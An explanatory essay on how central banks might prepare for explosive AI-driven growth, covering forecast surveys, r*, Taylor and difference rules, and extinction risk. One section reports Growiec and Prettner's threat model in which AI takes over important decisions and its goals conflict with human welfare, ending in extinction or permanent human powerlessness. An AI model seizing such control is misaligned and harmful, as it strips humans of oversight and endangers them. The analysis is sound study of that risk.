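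Central banks have also published alternative paths for potential output, a quantity they cannot observe. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada prepared two because it did not know how far the trade war with the United States would go. In the more severe one, broad tariffs damaged trend productivity much more. The Bank of Canada's *Potential output and the nominal neutral rate of interest* later used the milder path for comparison, since the broad tariffs had not materialised. Both scenarios were far less extreme than explosive growth.

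Bank supervisors go further and use improbable scenarios in setting requirements for banks. In the Fed's yearly stress test, unemployment usually reaches about 10 percent, and the results help determine how much capital the largest American banks must hold.

Climate scenarios extend the same approach to distant events. In 2021 the Bank of England asked large banks and insurers to estimate their losses over 30 years on three paths. On the hottest path, the world warms by 3.3°C by 2050, decades earlier than most climate models project. The Bank chose the early date so that firms would have to consider damage that might otherwise have fallen outside the exercise.

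These precedents show that official work can include improbable or distant scenarios, but explosive growth is harder to study. Supervisors can base a recession on 2008, and climate scientists have spent decades measuring how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide. Economists have no modern example of explosive growth, and they disagree about whether r* would soar or fall to near zero. A capital requirement that depended on such a scenario would be hard to defend, but the Bank of England did not use its climate exercise to set capital requirements either. It called the exercise exploratory and used it to find where firms were vulnerable, which would be a realistic aim for a first scenario of explosive growth.

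### When a central bank could ignore explosive growth

Most of the six reasons for leaving out explosive growth concern how forecasts work. A three-year horizon, a filter or a linear model would exclude it even if it were quite likely, so the public can infer very little about its probability from its absence. Only one reason, the lack of evidence, is directly about how likely explosive growth is, and productivity data are a weak guide to that.

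A central bank could still be right to ignore the scenario if explosive growth were close to impossible, or if knowing about the scenario would not change anything the bank does. Human extinction comes close to meeting the second condition, because no interest rate would matter afterwards and a central bank has few means of preventing it. But fear of extinction could raise r* beforehand.

Explosive growth is harder to call irrelevant. People would still have jobs, loans and savings, at least at first, and the central bank would have to set an interest rate while its estimates of potential output and r* were badly wrong. Staff have limited time and many other unlikely events to consider. But a small team could work out a few rough paths with little work, so ignoring explosive growth would be the better choice only if its probability were very low.

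## How likely the extreme cases are, and how much weight they deserve

The Dallas Fed and the BIS describe explosive growth without saying how likely it is. The closest thing to a probability from inside a central bank is in a 2026 Chicago Fed working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and their colleagues asked economists and others how capable AI will be by 2030 and how this will affect the American economy. The paper carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not the Fed's.

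### What economists expect from rapid progress

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts finished them. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers for experience and location, but they couldn't adjust for the traits that make someone willing to complete such a long survey about AI.

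Respondents considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, AI can do nearly all such jobs of up to five days, and robot taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and shortens years of research to months or days, while robots do housework faster than most people. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios cover AI's abilities but not how many firms use it.

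| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median growth forecast, 2025–29 | Median growth forecast, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6 percent | 2.0 percent a year | 2.0 percent a year |
| Moderate | 47.4 percent | 2.6 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Rapid | 14.0 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| All possibilities together | – | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent |

The median economist thinks that even if machines outperform people at most kinds of work by 2030, the economy will grow by only 3.5 percent a year two decades later. In that case, superforecasters expect 4.0 percent, the public 4.5 percent and AI experts 5.3 percent.

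The economists mostly cited slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Several also noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper for general readers. These are strong reasons to expect modest growth before 2030. They are weaker reasons to expect it in the late 2040s, because power stations take years rather than decades to build, and even electrification was largely complete within a few decades. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

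### The minority above 10 percent

Some respondents expect something close to explosive growth. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent a year or more in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. Few economists made that their central forecast, but about a quarter of them gave it at least a one-in-ten chance.

When Karger and colleagues combine all the economists' answers for the rapid scenario, growth in the late 2040s has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 8.4 percent, so its chance of exceeding 10 percent is smaller. Since rapid progress has a 14 percent probability, the chance of both rapid progress and growth above 10 percent is less than 1.4 percent. The total chance of growth above 10 percent also includes the small chance that it happens after slow or moderate progress by 2030.

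This is a useful rough figure, but the method is poorly suited to extremes. Respondents gave only three points on their range of forecasts, and Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve through them. Suppose an economist's middle forecast is 3.5 percent growth, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 7 percent. A bell curve through those points puts the chance of 20 percent growth at about one in a billion. The economist may think the chance is one in fifty, but the survey has no way to record that.

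Other researchers who have studied the question directly give much higher odds. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The two estimates have different conditions and dates, so they don't strictly conflict. But a central bank that wanted a single probability would have to choose from a range of about 1 percent to several tens of percent.

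### What the disagreement is about

People often assume that forecasts differ because some people believe in powerful AI and others don't. The economist Tom Cunningham argued this in 2025. Karger and colleagues find the opposite. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy explains 16.1 percent of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about how capable AI will be explains 0.3 percent. Money and Banking concludes that settling the debate about AI's capabilities would barely help the Fed. (Most of the remaining variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty.)

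Capabilities matter little in this survey because most economists expect so little growth from them. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If two economists at 7 and 20 percent both think rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, their average forecasts differ by only 0.13 points, but if both thought it would bring 30 percent growth, the difference would be about 3.6 points. Someone who accepts the theory of explosive growth should therefore still care a great deal about how fast AI is improving.

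The scenarios are also broad. The "Rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so two people who both chose it may have imagined very different levels of AI capability, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI instead. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, since the written explanations suggest that most respondents understood the scenarios similarly.

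### The expert panel's higher odds

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys several hundred experts every month. In February 2026 it asked them a shorter version of the same questions, and Karger and colleagues report the answers beside their own. The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. (The 14 percent figure is the average, which a few high answers pull up.) Part of the difference may come from AI's progress over the winter, and part from the two groups containing different people. AI has advanced considerably since February, so a new survey might well give a higher figure.

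The growth forecasts hardly changed. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP economist expects growth of 3.0 percent in the late 2020s and 4.0 percent in the late 2040s. The panel's AI experts expect 6.0 percent in the late 2040s, and a quarter of them expect more than 11 percent.

LEAP has also asked its members to rank AI's eventual importance against older technologies. According to Money and Banking, members most often placed it alongside electricity and the car, and gave it about a one-in-three chance of matching the printing press. Neither electricity nor the car accelerated American growth, so AI could be as important as they were without accelerating it either.

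### Three paths from the Anthropic Institute

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues ask what would have to be true of AI for growth to reach a given level, but they assign no probabilities to the answers. Charles Jones, one of the three leaders of the Fed's productivity task force, is a coauthor. He and the others state that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's. The company would profit if people believed the higher-growth scenarios, so it helps that readers can check the assumptions.

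The core of the model multiplies three numbers: the share of work tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and the gain in productivity when they do.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest path, 2030 | Substantial path, 2030 | Extreme path, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 14 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those for which people use AI | 10 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
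| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4 percent | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35 to 57 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |

On the extreme path, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and almost one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. Pay in those occupations ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other occupations, such as construction, 34 percent higher.

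In the extreme case, the share of work done with AI would have to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months. The substantial path requires it to double roughly every 14 months. A central bank can compare these rates with surveys of AI use long before the effect appears in GDP. On every path, AI makes little difference to the economy until after 2027.

Even 15 percent growth is below the 20 to 30 percent that economists often call explosive. In this model, it reflects a very large rise in the level of output within a few years, not the start of explosive growth. Growth would probably slow again once AI had spread through office work, unless AI kept improving quickly or robots took over physical work too. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. They also leave out the ways research could speed up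 automation, so faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity even on the extreme path. They call this estimate a likely lower bound.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. They asked when AI will manage eight increasingly difficult mental tasks, how widely people will use it, how much it will raise productivity, whether it will replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. The survey didn't ask for a GDP forecast, but when the researchers put the median answers into their model, GDP in 2030 came out 8 percent higher than without AI. Spread over six years, that is about 1.3 extra percentage points of growth a year.

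By contrast, the members of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey, who did forecast GDP directly, expected growth of 2.4 percent a year up to 2030, the same as in recent years. Perhaps people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out, such as a recession or weak consumer demand.

### How a small chance moves the average

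If a forecaster sees a 5 percent chance of 15 percent growth next year and a 95 percent chance of 2 percent growth, the most likely value is 2 percent but the mean is 2.65 percent (0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 2).

If whichever growth rate occurs then continues, the small chance of fast growth affects the mean more and more:

| Years | Output at 2 percent growth (starts at 100) | Output at 15 percent growth | Mean output | Constant growth rate that gives the same mean |
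|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 115 | 102.65 | 2.65 percent |
| 10 | 122 | 405 | 136 | 3.1 percent |
| 20 | 149 | 1,637 | 223 | 4.1 percent |
| 30 | 181 | 6,621 | 503 | 5.5 percent |

By year 30, a scenario with a 5 percent chance accounts for two thirds of mean output. A long-run average of this kind reflects the forecaster's most extreme scenario more than the likely outcome.

The mean also ignores how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, which γ measures. Suppose someone has a γ of 2, their consumption grows with the economy, and they care only about what they can consume in year 20. They would exchange the whole gamble for certain growth of about 2.2 percent a year, so the 5 percent chance of enormous wealth is worth only 0.2 points of growth to them. Each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, so a small chance of disaster can deserve much more weight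 than an equally small chance of abundance.

### Trading growth against extinction

In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones used this idea to ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Jones treats advanced AI as a single gamble that either makes everyone much richer or kills them. Growiec and Prettner build on that model. They imagine a planner who adds up human well-being over all future years, counts later years for less, and gives extinction a value of zero. The planner should build the AI if

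(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

Here p is the chance of extinction, W₁ is total well-being if the AI succeeds, and W₀ is total well-being without it. The highest acceptable p is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, well-being rises with wealth without limit, so large gains can justify large risks. If γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. With a γ of 2, people who consume 100 times the minimum needed to survive already have 99 percent of the highest possible well-being. Even infinite wealth could add only the last 1 percent, which would not justify risking everyone's life.

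Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75 percent a year without the AI. If the AI would raise growth to 30 percent and impatience is 3 percent a year, their planner would accept a risk of extinction of up to 45 percent when γ is 1, but only 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5. (Their text gives 0.0028 percent, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.) With γ at 1.5, the planner would still accept certain extinction 196 years after the AI takes control, because at 3 percent a year anything that far away counts for only 0.28 percent as much as it would today.

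These results also depend on a less visible assumption. They imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the bare minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar. With a γ of 1.5, such a person would give up about a third of a year's spending to live nine hours longer, which hardly anyone would do. If the minimum is $470 a year instead, the same formulas give much higher limits:

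| γ | Acceptable risk, minimum of $1 a year | Acceptable risk, minimum of $470 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 percent | 64 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent | 6.2 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent | 0.5 percent |

The main lesson still holds, since a planner with a γ of 2 would still refuse a 1 percent risk in return for 30 percent growth. But the model can't support a precise limit, and it leaves out medicine. If AI cured enough diseases, the planner would be weighing lives saved against lives risked, and the ceiling on the value of wealth would matter less.

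### How an AI catastrophe might come about

Growiec and Prettner arrange the possible futures as a tree of four yes-or-no questions. Does AI that can do all human work arrive? If so, does it take over the important decisions? If it does, do its goals conflict with human welfare from the start? If they don't, does it fail to correct its goals when circumstances change? If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the chance of extinction or permanent human powerlessness is about 19 percent, and the chance of explosive growth that ends well is about 6 percent.

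On this tree, abundance and extinction lie on the same branch. Growiec and Prettner think growth can explode only if AI takes over, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow everything down to human speed. This seems too strong, because humans could set broad goals while machines ran the factories and laboratories. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, growth explodes while people still do most research outside software. But anyone who models explosive growth should at least say who is in control, which the BIS does not do in its scenario.

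Growiec and Prettner also describe several ways a takeover could go wrong. The AI's goals might give no weight to people's welfare, or might leave out something people need, such as fresh water. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up for decades, or the AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it. In the slower cases, a central bank could face years of very fast growth before the disaster.

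Central banks might also see a healthy boom and no economic warning before a catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety researcher, who mainly expects growth to stay at 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies.

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ even more than growth forecasts do. Growiec and Prettner list probabilities from below 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Yudkowsky). On the prediction website Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 implied about a 3 percent chance that AI would wipe out all or nearly all of humanity by 2100. Forecasters there have little incentive to predict extinction, because they would not receive points for being right.

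### Whether extinction belongs in a central bank's work

Since no interest rate helps after extinction, a central bank can leave the event itself to governments and AI researchers. Fear of extinction could still concern it, because in the standard formula that fear raises r* by the yearly chance of the event. The long-run estimates translate into these effects:

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Yearly risk, if constant | Effect on r* |
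|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.04 percent | 0.04 points |
| 20 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.3 points |
| 50 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.9 points |

If savers share the Metaculus estimate, the effect is far too small to matter. If they came to believe in a 50 percent risk of extinction, it would be larger than most of the AI effects that central banks now study. The effect depends on what ordinary savers and investors believe, and bond prices give little sign that many of them see a large risk. For now, extinction seems to deserve an occasional research paper or seminar, such as the joint seminar of the Polish and Swiss central banks in October 2025 where Growiec and Prettner discussed it.

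Unlike extinction, a disaster that people survive would leave central banks with work to do. Warsh has warned about attacks on critical infrastructure, and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey mentioned war and social unrest among the dangers of rapid progress. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid and payment systems stopped half of all production for two weeks. The country would lose about 2 percent of a year's output. People would still need cash, wages and loans, and the central bank would be one of the few institutions able to provide them. The Fed runs Fedwire, through which American banks send one another large payments, and it can lend to banks that suddenly run short of money.

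Interest rates would be a minor part of a central bank's response to an attack that closed factories and shops. Such an attack would reduce both what the economy can produce and what people can buy, so the output gap might barely change even as output collapsed. Lower rates can't restart a power station, and the central bank would do far more good by keeping payments moving and solvent banks open.

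Growiec and Prettner's last danger, in which the AI stops working, could occur in a milder form without any takeover or attack. If most banks came to depend on the same two or three AI systems to approve loans and detect fraud, a fault in one of them could halt lending across the country. This could happen even if AI never raised growth by more than a few tenths of a percentage point, so a central bank has reason to study it however likely it thinks explosive growth is.

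## How a central bank can prepare without forecasting an explosion

If growth jumps, a central bank will have to set an interest rate using the estimates it already has. Its officials can work out beforehand how wrong that rate would be, and which ways of choosing it would do less harm, without deciding how likely the jump is.

### The Taylor rule with outdated estimates

Many central banks consult a formula that the Stanford economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. (He is not the Taylor who helps set British interest rates.) The Taylor rule is

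i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5x

Here i is the recommended interest rate, π is inflation, 2 is the inflation target and x is the output gap, all in percent.

Suppose that growth in both output and potential output rises from 2 to 10 percent a year. Inflation is at its 2 percent target and the true output gap is zero. r* rises from 1 to 9 percent, one percentage point for each extra point of growth. The central bank still believes that potential output grows by 2 percent a year and that r* is 1 percent.

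On the first day, the bank correctly believes that the output gap is zero, so the rule gives an interest rate of 3 percent (1 + 2). The right rate is 11 percent (9 + 2). After that, output grows 8 points a year faster than the bank's estimate of potential. The bank thinks the output gap is widening, and under the rule it raises the interest rate by half as much, or 4 points a year.

| Years since the jump | Apparent output gap | Rate under the rule | Right rate | Error |
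|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 3 percent | 11 percent | 8 points too low |
| 1 | 8 percent | 7 percent | 11 percent | 4 points too low |
| 2 | 16 percent | 11 percent | 11 percent | None |
| 3 | 24 percent | 15 percent | 11 percent | 4 points too high |
| 5 | 40 percent | 23 percent | 11 percent | 12 points too high |

Policy is too loose for two years and too tight after that. At the two-year mark, the bank sets exactly the right rate even though its estimates of r* and potential output are both badly wrong, because the two errors cancel out.

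The table shows how old estimates affect the rule and is not a forecast. Interest rates 8 points too low would soon push inflation up, and the rule adds 1.5 points of interest for every point of inflation, so the bank would tighten sooner. Staff would also revise their estimates, though past revisions to the output gap have come late. No central bank follows the rule mechanically. Warsh (2026) said in the Jackson Hole speech *In Our Time* that economists do not know enough for a Taylor rule to be "rigorously relied upon", and that the Fed would try to build more robust rules.

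Policy would be too loose for two years whatever the size of the jump. If growth rose only from 2 to 3 percent, and r* from 1 to 2 percent, the rule would at first set the interest rate one point too low, then raise it by half a point a year. Given the recent pickup in output per hour, this smaller jump is closer to what the Fed may face now.

The end of a boom could do more damage than its start. *AI and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026), a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, describes a path on which AI spreads through the economy, productivity growth returns to normal and r* falls back to its old level. If this happened after five years in the example, the right rate would drop to 3 percent, but a bank that still believed in a 40 percent output gap would set its rate at 23 percent.

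### How much depends on r*

The example's two years of loose policy follow from a simple link between growth and r*, which does not hold in some models. With Rachel's ratio of 1.5, r* would rise to 13 percent and policy would be too loose for three years. With the half-point average that Chow and colleagues found, r* would rise to 5 percent and policy would be too loose for one year. In Maresca's model of concentrated AI wealth, the safe rate falls to near zero, so policy would be too tight from the start. A central bank therefore cannot be sure whether its first mistake would cause inflation or unemployment. In all these cases, though, policy is too tight after three years, because by then the error in potential output is larger than any error in r*.

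The timing also depends on how quickly people notice faster productivity growth. In simulations that Williams reports from the New York Fed's model of the economy, real interest rates jump at once if households and firms recognise the faster growth immediately. If they learn gradually, they treat the first good years as a one-time gain, and real rates rise later. If r* in the example climbed by 2 points a year for four years instead of jumping, the right rate would start at 3 percent and rise more slowly than the rate under the rule, so there would be no loose phase.

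People have been slow to recognize shifts in productivity growth in the past. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) finds that a simple statistical filter closely matches how economists revised their long-run forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimates gradually for most of the 1970s, then cut them sharply in 1979, many years after productivity growth had slowed. Yearly productivity growth in the United States has swung between −2 and 7 percent, which makes a shift of one percentage point very hard to spot. A jump to 10 percent would fall outside that range, so people would probably notice it much sooner.

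### Rules that need fewer estimates

In *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, Orphanides and Williams (2002) looked for rules that do less harm when the central bank's estimates are wrong. They cite research in which the 95 percent confidence interval for r* is more than 7 percentage points wide if r* can change unpredictably over time. Centred on an estimate of 1 percent, such an interval would run from about −2.5 to 4.5 percent, which still would not include the 9 percent in the example.

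They recommend a difference rule, in which the central bank starts from its current interest rate and decides only how much to change it. One version uses output growth:

change in i = a(π − 2) + 0.5(output growth − potential growth)

The number a sets how strongly the bank reacts to inflation. The formula contains neither r* nor the level of potential output. Suppose a bank believes that output is 4 percent above potential, when output is actually at potential and both are growing by 2 percent. Under the Taylor rule, the bank would keep its interest rate 2 points too high for as long as the mistake lasted, while under the difference rule it would leave the rate unchanged.

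But the bank still has to estimate potential growth. In the jump example, it would compare growth of 10 percent with the 2 percent it believes is potential, and raise its rate by 4 percentage points every year. Starting from 3 percent, this is exactly the path in the table, so the difference rule would not help at all.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz make the same general point in the Money and Banking commentary and call the rule an improvement but not a complete solution. They cite Orphanides's finding that errors in early estimates of how the output gap is changing are about a tenth as large as those in early estimates of the gap itself. This smaller error is a good reason to use such a rule in ordinary times.

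The version that Orphanides and Williams test uses the change in unemployment instead of output growth, so the bank doesn't need an estimate of potential growth either. In the example, output keeps up with potential and unemployment stays the same, so the bank would hold its rate at 3 percent until inflation rose. Suppose inflation then settled at 4 percent and the bank raised its rate each quarter by half a point for every point of excess inflation. The right rate would be at least 13 percent (9 + 4), and the bank would need ten quarters to reach 13 percent. That is slow, but the bank would be moving its rate in the right direction and would have a reason to stop.

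This version of the rule protects a bank from a wrong estimate of the unemployment rate that is consistent with stable inflation, but not from a change in that rate, which AI might cause. If automation permanently raised it by 2 points, a bank that cut its interest rate by one point for each extra point of unemployment would cut by 2 points, even though the economy had no slack.

In their simulations of the American economy, Orphanides and Williams also found that a central bank does much more harm by underestimating the errors in these benchmarks than by overestimating them. If it trusts its estimates too much, it destabilises both inflation and unemployment, but the only loss from trusting them too little is a modest amount of useful information. They therefore advise central banks to act as if their estimates were even less certain than they seem.

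Later work supports difference rules in other settings. *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* (Orphanides and Williams, 2005) found that Taylor rules designed for a well-understood economy perform very poorly when the central bank and the public are still learning how the economy works, while difference rules perform well in both cases. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) found that a difference rule tuned to one of four economic models also worked well in the other three. All this research concerns economies that grow at a few percent a year, so it is strong evidence about a shift from 2 to 3 percent growth but much weaker evidence about a shift to 10 percent.

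### The case for small steps

Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) makes the classic argument for caution, that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it than one who knows. According to the Banque de France, Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, compared this to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength.

Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by d points. Each point of interest lowers inflation by k points on average, with a standard deviation of s. To make the expected squared miss as small as possible, the bank should raise its rate by

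dk/(k² + s²)

Suppose a central bank expects inflation to be 2 percentage points above target, and expects each point it adds to its interest rate to lower inflation by half a point. If it is certain of that effect, it should raise its rate by 4 points. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.25, it should raise the rate by 3.2 points, and if the standard deviation is 0.5, by only 2. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* explains that a larger move brings average inflation closer to the target but makes the result less predictable.

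Brainard's argument for caution applies when a central bank is unsure how strongly its policy affects the economy. If the bank knows how interest rates work but is unsure about the state of the economy, it should respond fully to its best estimate of that state. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz recommend caution in this case too, because a full response to noisy data is partly a response to noise. The two views are compatible because a good estimate already allows for noise. For example, if half of the variation in measured output gaps is error, the best estimate of the true gap is half the measured one.

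A bank that halved its response to the output gap in the example would raise its rate by 2 points a year instead of 4. Its policy would be too loose for four years instead of two, but its error in year five would be much smaller, because the rate would be 13 percent instead of 23. Caution could also make the period of loose policy more damaging if firms expected the bank to react weakly to inflation and raised their prices sooner.

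### Naming the paths and the evidence in advance

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz recommend that the Fed take small steps now and plan for large ones later. They want it to describe a range of plausible paths and state beforehand which evidence would make each one more or less likely. The Fed would then report on that evidence regularly and act decisively once the evidence made one path clearly the most likely. They think the Fed should warn the public early that it might move interest rates by a large amount, so that such a move does not come as a shock. In *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy*, SEACEN, a research and training centre for Asian central banks, similarly recommends making AI scenarios a regular part of policy discussions.

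A central bank may learn little about the pace of AI progress from the unemployment rate, because the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect similar unemployment under slow and rapid progress. Their forecasts for the share of working hours in which people use AI differ much more between those scenarios. A St. Louis Fed study put this share between 1.3 and 5.4 percent in late 2024, and experts expect about 18 percent by 2030. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also suggest watching AI's share of electricity use, as well as hiring and unit costs in the firms that use AI most. The Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI every two weeks, but nobody can yet link a firm's answers to its prices, staff numbers and output.

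They also want the Fed to publish each estimate of potential output and r* with its revision history. This would take little effort and would not require anyone to take a view on AI.

A central bank can say which evidence it will watch without saying what it will do to interest rates. This avoids Warsh's objection to announcing future policy, which is that officials who seem to have promised an interest rate find it harder to change course. Publishing the scenarios is riskier. In February 2026 a fictional account of mass unemployment caused by AI helped set off a fall of more than 800 points in the Dow Jones share index, although no economic data had changed. A similar story published by a central bank could have a larger effect.

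### Watching costs as well as output

The February episode comes from *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu 2026), a New York Fed staff report that divides AI's effects on a central bank's work into three parts. AI can change how booms and slumps affect inflation, shift potential output and r*, and make the financial system more fragile.

Lenzu suggests that central banks watch firms' costs more closely and rely less on the output gap. Suppose the wages and other costs of an hour's work rise by 6 percent in a year. If output per hour rises by 8 percent, the cost of each product falls by about 2 percent, and fast growth need not cause inflation. If output per hour rises by only 3 percent, the cost of each product rises by about 3 percent. A central bank can make this comparison without knowing potential output.

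However, the data have to measure real efficiency. Many studies of firms that use AI measure productivity by revenue, which also rises when a firm uses AI to charge customers more. Lenzu notes that firms seem to use AI more in marketing and customer support than in production or research, so some of the reported gains may reflect higher profits rather than lower costs.

The report also notes that a bank following a difference rule relies on inflation to detect its mistakes. If AI lets firms expand without much extra cost, inflation will react only weakly to excessive demand, and the bank will notice its mistake late. Pricing software could make inflation react more strongly by letting firms change prices more often. Lenzu thinks the net effect is uncertain and may differ between industries.

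In the report's worst combination, the costs of adopting AI push up prices while share prices depend on gains that have not arrived. Higher interest rates could then cause a crash, and lower ones would add to inflation. Lenzu argues that central banks need to address financial risks with separate tools, such as rules on how much capital lenders must hold.

### Leaving displaced workers to fiscal policy

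Interest rates affect the whole economy at once, so they are a poor tool for helping particular groups. In the Bank of England keynote, which drew on the notes with Juselius, Korinek called monetary policy a "blunt instrument" for responding when AI disrupts the labour market and demand falls short in some sectors. Taxes and government spending suit this problem better, and if the government deals with it, the central bank can concentrate on the economy as a whole.

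Suppose three million displaced workers each spend $20,000 less a year, a total of $60 billion. The government could replace this spending by paying them $60 billion in benefits. A central bank could raise total spending by the same amount with lower interest rates, but much of the money would go to people who can borrow for houses and cars, which unemployed workers often can't do. Lower rates would also add to the demand for builders, who would already be scarce on the Anthropic Institute's extreme path.

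In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Fed governor Cook (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Cook describes a boom in which unemployment rises despite strong growth, much like Warsh's second scenario. The Fed might then be unable to reduce unemployment by cutting rates without raising inflation, and education and workforce policies may suit the problem better.

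The difference between the two cases matters if the government does too little. In Korinek's case, weak spending would eventually pull inflation below target, and a rate cut would be a clumsy but useful substitute for government action. In Cook's case, inflation would not fall, and the central bank would have to choose between its inflation and employment goals. Benefits that rise automatically when an occupation loses jobs would reduce the risk of a slow political response, but only a legislature can create them.

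### What would still work under explosive growth

Any method that depends on a fixed estimate of potential growth would fail, including the Taylor rule and the output-growth version of the difference rule. The unemployment version would work better than its slow start in the example suggests. Suppose growth climbs from 10 to 20 percent over five years and r* rises with it by 2 points a year. A bank that raises its rate each quarter by half a point for every point of excess inflation can keep pace with r* while inflation is about 3 percent, one point above target. If r* rose by 8 points a year, inflation would have to be about 6 percent for the bank to keep pace. These figures assume steady unemployment and ignore the delay before interest rates take effect.

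A central bank would have to stop changing rates in small steps. The Fed normally meets eight times a year and often moves its rate by a quarter of a percentage point. At 2 points a year, an increase of 8 points would take four years. With steps of three quarters of a point, which the Fed used in 2022, it would take about 16 months.

Waiting for clear evidence works only if the evidence arrives early enough. In the earlier example of an explosion in year 50, growth took 15 years to climb from 4 to 10 percent, so a bank that noticed the change at 4 percent would have had plenty of time. The Anthropic Institute's extreme path would leave only two or three years, so a bank would need to act on data about AI use and investment before the change was clear in GDP. Warsh says he already watches changes in the growth rates of business investment and company earnings, which would distinguish acceleration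 from steady fast growth.

Cost data would remain useful, but as machines did more of the work, a central bank would learn less from wages and more from the prices of computing power and electricity. Government support would become more important as workers' share of income fell. The case for leaving that support to elected governments would also grow stronger, because a central bank does not have the authority to decide who receives most of a country's income.

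A central bank that supervises lenders could also estimate what very high interest rates would do to them. A ten-year bond that pays 3 percent a year would lose almost half its value if yields rose to 11 percent. In some models, safe rates fall to near zero instead, so the bank would have to test that case as well.
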